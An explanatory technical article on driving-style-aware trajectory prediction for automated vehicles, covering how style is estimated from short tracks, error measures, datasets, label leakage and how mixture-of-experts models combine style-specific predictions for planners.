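# Driving-style-aware motion prediction with mixture-of-experts models, and whether planners can safely rely on it

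## What is driving-style-aware motion prediction?

Driving-style-aware motion prediction forecasts where the vehicles around an automated car will be over the next few seconds, using an estimate of how aggressively or cautiously each driver tends to drive. Ordinary motion prediction, also known as trajectory prediction, uses information the car can measure or look up, such as a vehicle's position and speed and the layout of the road. Style-aware methods add the estimate of driving style, and some use it to choose which part of a neural network makes the forecast.

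### Perception, prediction and planning

Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes the fairly typical three-stage system used by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The perception stage uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to identify cars, cyclists and pedestrians and track how each is moving. The prediction stage turns the tracked scene into a bird's-eye image with about 60 layers of information, from which a neural network produces a probability distribution over the paths each road user might take, up to about 8 seconds ahead. The planner then uses these possible paths and their probabilities to choose the car's own path and speed. The system recalculates its predictions every tenth of a second.

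Planners typically use predicted paths to reject unsafe manoeuvres and compare the rest, as *ProDrive* (2026), a paper on joining prediction and planning more closely, points out. A gap in traffic looks safe to enter if no predicted path runs through it. Kapania (2025), of the developer Motional, writes in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* that predictions originally fed a separate rule-based planner, but companies now increasingly extend the same networks to propose paths for the car itself. The car's choice still depends on how the network predicts other road users will move.

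Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* that a predictor should return a set of plausible paths for each vehicle, because a driver's intent is hidden and past movement may not reveal it. They warn that a set with poor coverage can miss the path the vehicle actually takes. *Apollo World* (2026), a technical report from Baidu, uses the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the oncoming car may carry on or slow down and a pedestrian may step onto the crossing. Predicting several such futures, each with its own probability, is called multimodal prediction.

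### Two drivers at a yellow light

*Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (Zheng, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard illustration of why style might matter. A car approaches a junction where the yellow light will turn red just as the car arrives. One driver brakes early to stop gently, while another accelerates to get across, even though both want to go straight on, face the same road and traffic, and have driven identically up to that moment.

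Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), 30 metres from the stop line, with two seconds of yellow left. After one, two, three and four seconds, the braking driver would have covered roughly 12, 21, 26 and 28 metres, stopping just short of the line. The accelerating driver would have covered roughly 15, 30, 46 and 62 metres. A predictor that can return only one path, and is trained to keep its average error small, will tend towards a path between the two that neither driver would take, with the car 15 metres past the stop line after four seconds and moving through the junction at about half speed.

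Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that driving style explains the difference between the two outcomes, but the example can't prove it. *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) offers some support. It describes a "dilemma zone" where a fast-arriving driver must either brake hard or go through, and notes that some people prefer late, hard braking while others brake softly. But style may matter less than the example suggests. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment with real drivers and a traffic light that turned yellow when the car reached a chosen position. From a single observation at that instant, the model predicted whether the driver would stop and how the car would then move, with an average distance error of 0.62 metres.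 This result suggests that the situation when the light turns yellow, such as the car's speed and distance to the line, determines many of these decisions.

### Style, intent and context

Driving style is a driver's tendency to drive more or less aggressively than others would with the same goal in the same situation. The comparison has to be with drivers in the same situation because circumstances also change how people drive. Someone who brakes hard because a lorry has pulled out, or slows down on ice, is reacting to the conditions, not showing a style.

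Traffic psychologists have tried for decades to define driving style. In *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 100 works and found definitions ranging from "a way of thinking for daily driving" to one broad enough to cover driving behaviour in general. They defined it as a habitual way of driving that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers, excluding behaviour determined by the driving context alone. Their definition also lets one driver have several styles for different conditions. This is in tension with Zheng and colleagues' assumption that style is constant within each recorded trajectory, although both could hold if a driver changed style only between trips.

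Intent is where the driver is going, such as straight on, left at the junction or off at the next exit. Context is the road and the traffic, including signals, weather and other vehicles. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), a survey of 200 driver models, distinguishes intentions, which are what a driver is trying to do, from traits, which affect how the driver does it. Style is one trait, along with skill, fatigue and distraction. Style, intent and context can each produce the same visible behaviour. A sharp lane change might come from an aggressive driver, a mild one about to miss an exit, or any driver avoiding a stopped van.

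The line between intent and style is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In the taxonomy of Brown and colleagues, intentions include complying with a traffic signal and yielding to a merging car. By that definition, stopping at the yellow light is an intention, and style is at most a reason for it. The yellow-light example illustrates style only if intent means the route.

Most studies sort drivers into two or three categories, usually variants of aggressive, moderate and conservative. A vehicle's style label is the category a method assigns to it. A more careful method gives a style probability, for instance 70% conservative, 20% moderate and 10% aggressive. Brown and colleagues found in 2020 that models of intent mostly kept a probability for each possibility, while models of traits almost always gave a single estimate. This has begun to change. Wu (2025), for example, builds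 a probabilistic representation of style into the predictor. The categories remain loosely defined. According to Zheng and colleagues, no standard method exists for measuring style from recorded movement. *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021) cautions that hand-assigned labels are likely to be noisy, since ideas of aggressive driving differ between individuals and cultures.

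### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains several sub-networks, called experts, each of which specialises in one part of the data. A router, or gate, determines which experts handle a given input and how much weight each one gets. People usually choose this design because only a few experts run for each input, so even a large model needs little compute, as *ViTE* (2025), a paper on predicting pedestrians, explains. For driving style, the appeal is that one expert can learn from cautious drivers and another from aggressive ones, so neither has to fit both styles. Under hard routing, the model sends a vehicle to only one expert. Under soft routing, it uses several and combines their outputs. Misrouting happens when the model picks an expert that does not fit what the driver actually does. The consequences are worse under hard routing, because no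 other expert contributes a path.

Some style-aware predictors have a different structure. In a 2020 method by Xing, Lv and Cao, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, all vehicles share one recurrent layer and the style then selects a separate output network, which is close to hard routing. *A Driving-Style-Adaptive Framework for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each style its own set of simple mathematical curves and combines them into a path. *Interaction-aware and driving style-aware trajectory prediction for heterogeneous vehicles* (Zhang, Xing and Wang, 2025) finds three styles among cars following other cars and uses them in a predictor built on attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the scene.

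### Error measures and datasets

Suppose the driver at the yellow light accelerates and covers 15, 30, 46 and 62 metres, and a predictor has returned two paths. Its braking path (12, 21, 26, 28) is wrong by 3, 9, 20 and 34 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of those errors, 16.5 metres, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them, 34 metres. The other path (15, 29, 45, 61) is wrong by 0, 1, 1 and 1 metres, so its ADE is 0.75 metres and its FDE is 1 metre. Benchmarks commonly score only the best path in the set, so this predictor gets a minADE of 0.75 metres and a minFDE of 1 metre. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no path ends near the true endpoint, often within 2 metres. This case is not a miss, but without the second path it would be, and the minFDE would be 34 metres.

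The "min" measures ignore probability. The predictor scores the same whether it gave the accelerating path a 90% chance or a 1% chance, though a planner might treat those two forecasts very differently. The Brier-minFDE partly fixes this by adding a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the best path. The penalty is 0.01 when p is 90% and about 0.98 when p is 1%. Calibration tests the probabilities directly. About one in ten of all the paths given a 10% chance should come true. Studies of motorway traffic often report the root-mean-square error instead, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large errors more weight.

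A better score does not guarantee better driving. Kapania reports that improvements in aggregate measures did not always carry over to the road, and that Motional therefore also measures how early a model anticipates a vehicle cutting in. For Baidu's traffic model in *Apollo World*, a final round of training that penalised collisions cut the collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, although the ADE over four seconds worsened from 0.74 to 0.78 metres.

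Five collections of recorded traffic recur throughout the research:

- NGSIM, from the US Federal Highway Administration, holds camera recordings from the mid-2000s, best known for two Californian freeways.
- highD holds drone recordings of German motorways, with about 110,000 vehicles.
- Argoverse, from the former developer Argo AI, holds short urban scenes that test cars recorded in American cities.
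- nuScenes, from Motional, holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore.
- Waymo Open Motion covers city driving and busy intersections, with pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles, 9-second tracks, and a test on pairs of interacting road users, as *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out.

None of the five benchmarks records how the drivers around the recording car or under the drone usually drive. Researchers have to infer any style label from the movement itself, often from a few seconds of it, which is a technical problem. Zheng and colleagues add that such benchmarks mostly sample safe, everyday driving, which leaves few examples of the unusual drivers for whom a style label might help most.

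### Other people's style and the car's own

Much of the research with "style" in the title is about how the automated car itself should drive, rather than how to predict other drivers. *D3-MoE* (2026) uses a router and experts to give the car a controllable style. In *Drive My Way* (2026), the car follows instructions. When an oncoming vehicle enters its lane, it accelerates and swerves right if told to drive aggressively, and slows down early if told to drive conservatively. Press reports about pushy robotaxis are also about the car's own driving. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes Waymo's cars changing lanes more assertively in San Francisco.

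Driving-style-aware prediction can also be confused with simulation. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) links experts to learned interaction styles so that simulated drivers can test an automated car, and the chosen style fixes the set of experts for the whole run. In all these systems somebody chooses the style, whereas a predictor on the road has to infer it, possibly from three seconds of observation, and can get it wrong.

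### What operators disclose

Companies that run driverless cars publish a fair amount about prediction, but their public accounts do not describe explicitly inferring other drivers' style. Waymo says that its system predicts the "many possible paths" other road users may take. Its more technical account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a model that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths for the car, with a separate onboard layer to check those paths. Neither account mentions driver style. Amazon Science's description of Zoox comes closest, with a layer of the input image that can mark a pedestrian holding a phone, but this is evidence of distraction at that moment rather than of habit. Motional collects extra training data on vehicles "performing aggressive maneuvers at intersections", as Kapania puts it, but "aggressive" here describes the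 manoeuvre rather than the driver.

Baidu, whose Apollo Go service runs robotaxis, publishes an aggressiveness setting for the simulated traffic in *Apollo World*. In a set of dense interactions, the rate of collisions with the automated car was 2.1% with the most conservative traffic, 3.8% at the default setting and 15.6% with the most aggressive. These results are a decent reason to care how aggressive surrounding drivers are, but they don't show that Baidu's cars estimate aggressiveness on the road.

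Motherboard reported on an old Google patent application for detecting aggressive drivers and adjusting the car's driving in response, though a patent application is poor evidence of what any car runs today. A company's silence about driving style is also weak evidence that its software ignores style. A large network trained on millions of recorded interactions may pick up something like style from how a vehicle has been moving, even without a component labeled "style". Brown and colleagues similarly treat the uninterpretable parameters of neural networks as an implicit representation of driver traits.

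An explicit label, though, can cause a planner to overlook a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose an automated car is at the yellow light, waiting to turn left across the path of the oncoming driver. The predictor labels that driver conservative and uses the conservative expert, whose predicted paths all end at the stop line. The planner therefore treats the junction as clear and begins the turn, but the driver accelerates. The opposite mistake would only have made the car wait a few seconds unnecessarily. The safety question is whether a style estimate based on a few seconds of movement is reliable enough for a planner to depend on.

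## How is a driver's style estimated from a few seconds of movement?

Every method starts with a track, which is a list of one vehicle's positions, usually ten per second. Researchers calculate features from it, such as average acceleration or the gap to the car ahead. To turn these features into a style label or probability, they have tried fixed thresholds, surveys of human judges, clustering, and models of how people follow other cars.

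### Features of the movement

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Stamping on the brake pedal produces more jerk than squeezing it, even if the car ends up slowing equally hard. Time headway measures how closely one car follows another. It is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, so a driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 24 metres behind another car, has a headway of 1.2 seconds.

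Small position errors grow at each step when speed, acceleration and jerk are calculated in turn from a car's positions. Suppose one position in a ten-per-second track is 10 centimetres too far forward. The car appears to travel 1 m/s too fast for a tenth of a second and then 1 m/s too slowly, which implies braking at 20 m/s², about twice the pull of gravity. Gomes and Wolf (2021), in *Driving Style Recognition Using Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Inference System*, found that acceleration calculated from the raw positions in the Argoverse dataset averaged 36.6 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The average fell to 6.3 m/s² with an extended Kalman filter, which corrects the positions using equations of vehicle motion, and to 1.2 m/s² with a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a smooth curve through neighbouring points. The two filters' results differed even more for sideways jerk, by a factor of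 about 50, so a threshold for "aggressive" jerk that works with one filter can't be used with the other.

The estimate also depends on how long the driver is observed. Gomes and Wolf point out that days or weeks of driving can reveal a consistent habit, but a predictor has only a few seconds of movement, which may reflect a passing mood or a reaction to traffic. Gomes and Wolf also describe an older jerk-based method that Murphey, Milton and Kiliaris tested on windows of 3, 6, 9 and 15 seconds, and it worked best at 6 and 9.

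### The inverse cruise ratio

One of the simplest style measures is the share of time a vehicle spends braking or changing lanes. In *A Double-Layer LSTM Model Based on Driving Style and Adaptive Grid*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the inverse cruise ratio and calculate it over the past 12 seconds. A vehicle counts as braking if its average speed falls by 20% over three seconds. They classify drivers with a ratio of up to 0.12 as conservative, those above 0.24 as aggressive, and those in between as "general".

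Fan and colleagues assumed that the shares of conservative, general and aggressive drivers were about 4:4:2, as an earlier study had reported. They calculated the ratio for 11,779 NGSIM tracks and set the thresholds to reproduce that split, which put 39%, 39% and 21% of the tracks in the three classes. The method would therefore have classed about a fifth of all the drivers as aggressive even if half of them had been reckless.

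In a 12-second window, the two thresholds correspond to 1.4 and 2.9 seconds of braking or lane changing. If a braking event counts for the full three seconds used to detect it, a single event gives a ratio of 0.25 and an "aggressive" label. A careful driver slowing for a queue would then get the same label as someone weaving through it. The window length also affects accuracy. The predictor's error five seconds ahead was 4.37 metres with a 12-second window and 4.63 metres with a 14-second window, compared with 4.60 metres without a style label.

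### Asking people: the TDBM matrix

Cheung, Bera and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Driver Behaviors using Trajectory Features for Vehicle Navigation*, present Trajectory to Driver Behavior Mapping (TDBM), which uses features of a car's track to predict how people would rate its driver. To collect ratings as labels, they rendered recorded traffic from about 500 metres of the I-80 freeway in California as video with a game engine and highlighted one car in each clip. They then asked 100 participants how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the driver was aggressive, reckless, threatening, careful, cautious or timid.

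The researchers began with ten candidate features. They used Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero, to choose five:

- Weaving is how much the car drifts from side to side within its lane, leaving out lane changes.
- Relative speed is how much faster the car travels than its neighbours. Closer neighbours count for more, and neighbours that are faster than the car count for nothing.
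- Gap is the distance to the car ahead.
- Average speed is the car's own.
- Sideways jerk is the jerk associated with changing lanes.

Each label has a constant and a weight for every feature. A vehicle's score for a label is the weighted sum of its features plus the constant, and the vehicle gets the label with the highest score. The table shows the published weights, and the last column scores an invented driver who is much faster than the surrounding cars. On a scale where 0 is the 5th percentile of the recorded traffic and 1 is the 95th, the driver's features are 0.2 for weaving, 0.8 for relative speed, 0.3 for gap, 0.6 for average speed and 0.4 for sideways jerk.

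| Label | Weaving | Relative speed | Gap | Average speed | Sideways jerk | Constant | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.63 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.82 | 0.88 | −2.58 | 0.70 |
| Reckless | 1.58 | 3.08 | −0.45 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −1.67 | 0.95 |
| Threatening | 1.35 | 4.08 | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.28 | −1.99 | 1.00 |
| Careful | −1.51 | −3.17 | 1.06 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 1.39 | −1.03 |
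| Cautious | −2.47 | −2.60 | 1.43 | 0.98 | −0.82 | 1.27 | −0.62 |
| Timid | −3.59 | −2.19 | 1.75 | 1.73 | −0.30 | 0.61 | −0.42 |

The "threatening" score is 0.27 + 3.26 − 0.17 − 0.26 − 0.11 − 1.99 = 1.00, and relative speed contributes nearly all of the positive part. "Reckless" scores 0.05 points lower. That gap is far too small to mean anything, even though the mapping's average error in cross-validation was below one point on the seven-point scale. The participants didn't separate the six words very well either. Cheung and colleagues found that a single dimension, from dangerous to safe, accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratings, and used it as an overall safety score.

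Zheng and colleagues later applied the matrix to nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo Open Motion and DISC, a set of simulated pre-crash scenarios that people drove in virtual reality. They report no aggressive, cautious or timid vehicles in any of the four, and suggest that the datasets may lack unusual drivers or that TDBM may not suit general traffic. However, the same paper compares timid vehicles with reckless ones in two of the datasets, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

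The second explanation looks more likely. Zheng and colleagues set a vehicle's relative speed to zero when it has no neighbours, and they report that its label then defaults to "threatening". But on the scale used in the table, "careful" always scores higher than "threatening" when relative speed is zero and the other features are between 0 and 1. The later study's features were probably on a different scale from the one the weights were fitted to. This can easily happen because weaving and relative speed are totals over time, so a longer clip gives larger values for identical driving.

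### Clustering

Clustering needs neither judges nor labels. The most common method, k-means, places k centres among the vehicles' features, assigns each vehicle to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vehicles, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. As *Integrating fuzzy trajectory data and artificial intelligence methods* (2022) sets out, the aim is to minimise

E = Σᵢ Σₓ ‖x − μᵢ‖²

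where x is the feature vector of a vehicle in cluster i and μᵢ is that cluster's centre. E is the total squared distance between the vehicles and their centres. A Gaussian mixture describes each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, so it can give a vehicle a 60% probability of belonging to one cluster and 40% to another. Xing, Lv and Cao used a Gaussian mixture to define the three styles in their 2020 predictor.

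Minimizing E can't determine the number of clusters, k, because E keeps falling as k rises and reaches zero when every vehicle has its own cluster. Researchers usually choose k with the elbow method, which plots E against k and picks the point where the curve stops falling steeply. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) chose four groups this way. *Integrating fuzzy trajectory data and artificial intelligence methods* used three styles because most earlier studies had used two or three.

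Different procedures often group the same drivers differently. In *Driver Profiling and Bayesian Workload Estimation Using Naturalistic Peripheral Detection Study Data* (2023), hierarchical clustering of answers to a driving-style questionnaire gave three clusters, a Gaussian mixture gave ten, and k-means gave no clear number. *BROOK Dataset* (2022) used a method that finds dense regions in the data and got between three and eight clusters across nine combinations of settings. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) divided 20 drivers into mild, normal and dynamic clusters, which overlapped heavily. These results are what one would expect if style varies continuously and has no natural groups.

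Zheng and colleagues' kinematic-based driving style clustering (KDSC) sorts tracks into two clusters, "aggressive" and "normal". It is agglomerative, meaning every track starts as its own cluster and the algorithm merges the most similar clusters until two remain. The features are the largest acceleration or braking, the variance of acceleration, the variance of speed, and a dimensionless measure, γ, meant to capture rapid changes in motion. They chose two clusters because the separation was good enough to interpret, and these four features because they separated the clusters best and matched intuition. Average speed wasn't a feature, but it still differed significantly between the clusters, which they take as a sign that KDSC finds real differences in driving.

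The method finds differences in movement, but these may not be differences in style. Zheng and colleagues' example of an aggressive driver is a car in nuScenes that brakes sharply at an intersection, and their example of a normal driver is one that slows smoothly. The sharp braking might be a habit, or somebody might have stepped into the road. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the movement may not be separable from the surroundings.

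Gomes and Wolf's results show that clustering can produce misleading style labels. They ran k-means with three clusters on Argoverse, and an expert then named the clusters calm, moderate and aggressive. When they preprocessed the data with a Savitzky-Golay filter, the clusters' average speeds were 5.2, 10.3 and 15.8 m/s, but the "calm" cluster had the highest average acceleration and deceleration. The algorithm had mostly sorted the scenes by speed, so "calm" may largely mean slow traffic and "aggressive" a clear road. When they used a Kalman filter instead, the clusters differed mainly in sideways jerk, so the meaning of "aggressive" depended on the preprocessing.

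They also calculated the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when items are close to their own cluster and far from the others. With the Kalman filter, k-means scored 0.57 and the Gaussian mixture 0.28. With the Savitzky-Golay filter, the scores were 0.40 and 0.16. These scores measure how compact and separate the clusters are, so a clear division by speed would also score well.

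Some methods cluster moments of driving rather than drivers. *HTSA-LSTM* (2025) slides a short window along each track, computes how the measurements within it vary together, and sorts the segments into five groups without predefined labels. This avoids assuming that each driver has a single style, but the groups are closer to describing what the car is doing now than how its driver usually drives.

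### A first impression from a car-following model

A clustering method that needs 15 seconds of data is of little use for a car that has just come into view. *Driving Style Recognition at First Impression for Online Trajectory Prediction* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) splits style estimation into a slow stage done in advance and a fast stage done on the road. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predicts with a simple formula, while current systems use large networks. However, its fast stage shows clearly how online estimation works.

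For the slow stage, they extracted 833 pairs of cars from I-80 recordings in which one followed the other for at least 15 seconds, and set 167 pairs aside for testing. They calculated 13 features of speed, acceleration and gap, compressed them into two combined features that kept about 95% of the variation, and ran k-means with three clusters, a number chosen by the elbow method. They called 61% of the drivers "relatively aggressive", 31% neutral and 7% timid. Fan and colleagues labelled 21% of drivers aggressive in NGSIM, which includes the I-80 recordings, so the share evidently depends a great deal on who does the labelling.

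Xu and colleagues then fitted the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how a driver follows another car, to each cluster. The model gives the driver's acceleration as

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d\*/d)²]

where v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, d the gap ahead and d\* the gap the driver wants. When the two cars travel at the same speed, d\* is a minimum gap plus v times the preferred time headway. When the driver is closing in on the car ahead, the formula makes d\* larger. The timid cluster had a preferred headway of 1.9 seconds and a minimum gap of 4.5 metres. The neutral and aggressive clusters both had a headway of 1.0 second, and differed mainly in their minimum gaps of 2.9 and 0.1 metres. At 10 m/s, the three types would want gaps of about 23.5, 12.9 and 10.1 metres.

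On the road, the method chooses among the three driver types by maximum likelihood. For every tenth of a second, it calculates how each type would accelerate in the observed situation and compares this with the driver's actual acceleration. It assumes that real drivers deviate from the formula by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s². It then adds up each type's log-probabilities over all frames and picks the type with the highest total.

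For example, when a driver is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a car at the same speed, the model with fitted parameters predicts that an aggressive driver would accelerate at 0.22 m/s², a neutral one would accelerate at 0.13 m/s², and a timid one would brake at 0.62 m/s². If the driver is actually accelerating at 0.20 m/s², one frame practically rules out "timid", because the observed acceleration is more than five standard deviations from the timid prediction. The same frame barely separates the other two styles, with odds of 1.1 to 1 in favour of "aggressive".

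This method reduced the root-mean-square error over five seconds to 1.42 metres. The headline reduction of up to 37.7% is relative to the 2.28 metres obtained with IDM parameters from the literature, which were not fitted to this traffic. The reduction of up to 24.4% is relative to the 1.88 metres obtained with a single set of parameters fitted to all the drivers together. Only the 24.4% measures the benefit of knowing the style, because the 37.7% also includes the benefit of fitting the model to this traffic. A simpler method, which recalculated the 13 features and chose the nearest cluster, reached only 1.83 metres, 2.7% better than the single set, and needed at least two seconds of data to beat it.

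The maximum-likelihood method had a smaller error than the alternatives even with a tenth of a second of data. Such a short observation can be informative because the gap to the car ahead at a given speed is visible immediately and already reflects how the driver has been following. However, Xu and colleagues chose the noise level after trying a range of values on the test vehicles, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

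A few seconds of movement can't reveal every parameter of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, explain that steady following reveals the minimum gap and preferred headway, free acceleration reveals the maximum acceleration, and only an open road reveals the desired speed. They fitted the IDM to highD drivers in stop-and-go traffic, using recordings of at least 50 seconds each. For one car, four versions of the statistical model gave headways between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds, but desired speeds between 15.6 and 29.6 m/s. A track recorded in a queue therefore wouldn't show whether the driver prefers to drive fast.

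### From a label to a probability

Choosing only the best-fitting style discards information about how well the other styles fit. Bayes' rule keeps this information by giving each style a probability. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability of each style before observing the vehicle. For any two styles, each observation then multiplies the odds of the first over the second by how many times more likely that observation is under the first.

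Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 80% of drivers are cautious and 20% are aggressive. Headways follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds for cautious drivers, and a mean of 1.0 second and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds for aggressive ones. The car measures another driver's headway as 1.2 seconds. The probability density at 1.2 seconds is 0.27 for a cautious driver and 0.88 for an aggressive one, so this headway is 3.2 times as likely from an aggressive driver. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 to 1 by 3.2 gives 0.8 to 1, which raises the probability that the driver is aggressive from 20% to about 45%.

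Observing another, independent headway of 1.2 seconds multiplies the odds by 3.2 again and raises the probability to about 72%. The two observations are independent if the driver had a new chance to choose a different gap, for example behind another car a minute later.

Suppose the software instead takes ten video frames from a single second. The headway is about 1.2 seconds in all of them, because a gap hardly changes in a second. If the software treats the frames as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3.2 ten times. The odds become about 30,000 to 1, and the probability of "aggressive" exceeds 99.9%. That probability is far too high because the ten frames effectively repeat one measurement, and the correct figure is still close to 45%.

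Driver models often treat frames as independent. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) gives the formula for this assumption, in which the driver's acceleration is the IDM's prediction plus fresh random noise at every step. The same paper lists causes of error that would persist from frame to frame, such as the leader's brake lights, which the IDM ignores. The maximum-likelihood step of Xu and colleagues also treats frames as independent. In the example of the gently accelerating driver, 20 identical frames would turn odds of 1.1 to 1 into almost 10 to 1. Their method outputs only the most likely style, so these odds don't appear in its results, but they would affect a version that turned the totals into probabilities.

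Zhang and Sun measured how long a driver's deviations from the IDM persist. Deviations roughly 1.5 seconds apart had a correlation of about 0.6, and the correlation vanished only after about five seconds. Their fitted curve gives a correlation above 0.99 for deviations a tenth of a second apart, so the 30 frames in three seconds of video at ten frames per second provide far fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence. To correct for this, they model the correlation explicitly, so that each new frame counts only for the information it adds.

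The prior also matters when there is little evidence. In the headway example, a prior of 21% aggressive, the share Fan and colleagues found, would rise to 46% after one observation. A prior of 61%, the share in the first-impression study, would rise to 83%. The two studies define "aggressive" differently, so neither figure is a proper prior for this example, but a developer still needs a source for the prior.

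More observation time helps if the driver's style stays the same. Xu and colleagues keep adding data for as long as a vehicle is in view, and they note that this becomes a problem if the style changes. The older data then outweighs the newer data. A driver who follows patiently for a minute and then loses patience would still be labeled calm for some time.

### Learned style vectors

Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Condensed Representation Learning for Interactive Driving Styles Recognition* that fixed categories ignore differences between drivers in the same category, and that a single aggressiveness score reduces complex behaviour to one number. A neural network can instead describe each driver with a style vector, a short list of numbers whose meanings nobody specifies beforehand.

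*Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* estimates driving style with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a vehicle's track into the mean and spread of a two-dimensional normal distribution. The decoder takes a point drawn from that distribution and tries to reconstruct the whole track. It receives the same point at every time step, so the point's two coordinates are most useful if they capture something that stays constant throughout the track, such as how closely the driver follows the car ahead.

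To test whether the vectors captured driving style, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell aggressive from conservative drivers using the vectors alone. It was right 98% of the time, compared with 60% for vectors from an earlier method whose decoder only had to reproduce the driver's action at each moment. The earlier method had learned short-term features such as acceleration.

But the 98% comes from an easy test, with only simulated tracks and two types of driver. Conservative drivers kept gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 metres and aggressive ones 0.3 to 0.5 metres, so the two types never overlapped, and their desired speeds also differed. Even so, very short tracks and tracks with in-between gaps landed in a region where the two types mixed. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024), which uses a similar model, states that the network can capture a trait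 only if drivers with different traits produce separable tracks.

The spread of the distribution is not a style probability, and it may not reflect how uncertain the estimate is. Training includes a term that pulls the distribution toward a standard bell curve, but in this study that term has a weight of only 0.00000005, so training does almost nothing to widen the spread when the estimate is uncertain.

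The system of Li, Wang and colleagues uses contrastive learning on real I-80 traffic. The network learns to give similar vectors to track segments from the same vehicle and different vectors to segments from different vehicles. Segments from one vehicle also tend to share a lane, a level of congestion and an engine, and the network could match them by those features, so a further module is meant to filter out information about the scenario. The reported result is a 28% gain in an entropy measure of how varied the vectors are. Varied vectors show that the network distinguishes vehicles but not that it distinguishes drivers, since a heavily loaded lorry may well appear calm even if its driver is impatient.

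### Label leakage

Label leakage can occur with all these methods. It means computing a style label from the same future movement that the model is supposed to predict, which can make the label look far more useful than it is.

Because the two drivers at the yellow light have identical past movement, a style label can separate them only if it is based on the whole clip, which includes the braking or the speeding up. A predictor that received this label as an input would already have information about the movement it is supposed to predict. It would score very well on recordings but lose its advantage on the road, where no future movement is available to compute the label.

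Datasets come as finished clips, so it is easy to estimate a driver's style using movement that a forecaster should not have access to. Gomes and Wolf calculate their features over all five seconds of each Argoverse scene, which is fine for classifying driving that has already happened. But in the Argoverse forecasting task, a model is given the first two seconds and must predict the other three, so using those labels as input would reveal information about the movement it is supposed to predict. Whole-clip labels can still serve as training targets for a network that estimates style from the first two seconds, or be used to sort test results by style.

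Smoothing can also leak information about the future into the model's input if a researcher smooths the whole track before splitting it into past and future, even if every feature comes from the past part. A Savitzky-Golay filter normally uses points on both sides of the one it is correcting. With a window of ten points at ten per second, the smoothed position at the last observed moment depends on about half a second of future movement.

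The inverse cruise ratio avoids the main problem because Fan and colleagues calculate it from the past 12 seconds only. They set the two thresholds using all 11,779 tracks, including those in the test set, but two numbers can't carry much information about any one vehicle. A bigger concern is that the comparison is uneven. Both versions of their predictor see three seconds of past movement, but the style label adds information from the nine seconds before that, so some of the improvement may come simply from watching the vehicle for longer.

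## How does a mixture-of-experts model turn a style into a predicted path?

For each vehicle, the router uses the car's observations to assign each expert a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each expert predicts where the vehicle will go. The model can combine these predictions in two ways that look similar but give a planner very different information.

### Averaging paths or keeping them apart

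One way is to average the experts' outputs:

y = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x)

where x is the input, fₖ(x) is the path that expert k predicts, and wₖ is that expert's weight. The other way is to have each expert return a probability distribution over paths, pₖ, and to add up the distributions:

p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y | x)

Wan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *GEMINUS*, use the second form to describe a model that plans an automated car's own path.

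Suppose a cautious expert predicts that an oncoming car will travel 30 metres in the next few seconds, an aggressive expert predicts 39 metres, and the router gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The mixture keeps both predictions, with a 70% chance of about 30 metres and a 30% chance of about 39. Averaging them gives 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 39 = 32.7 metres, which neither expert predicts. If each expert's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the mixture's probability density is nearly 40 times lower at 32.7 metres than at 30.

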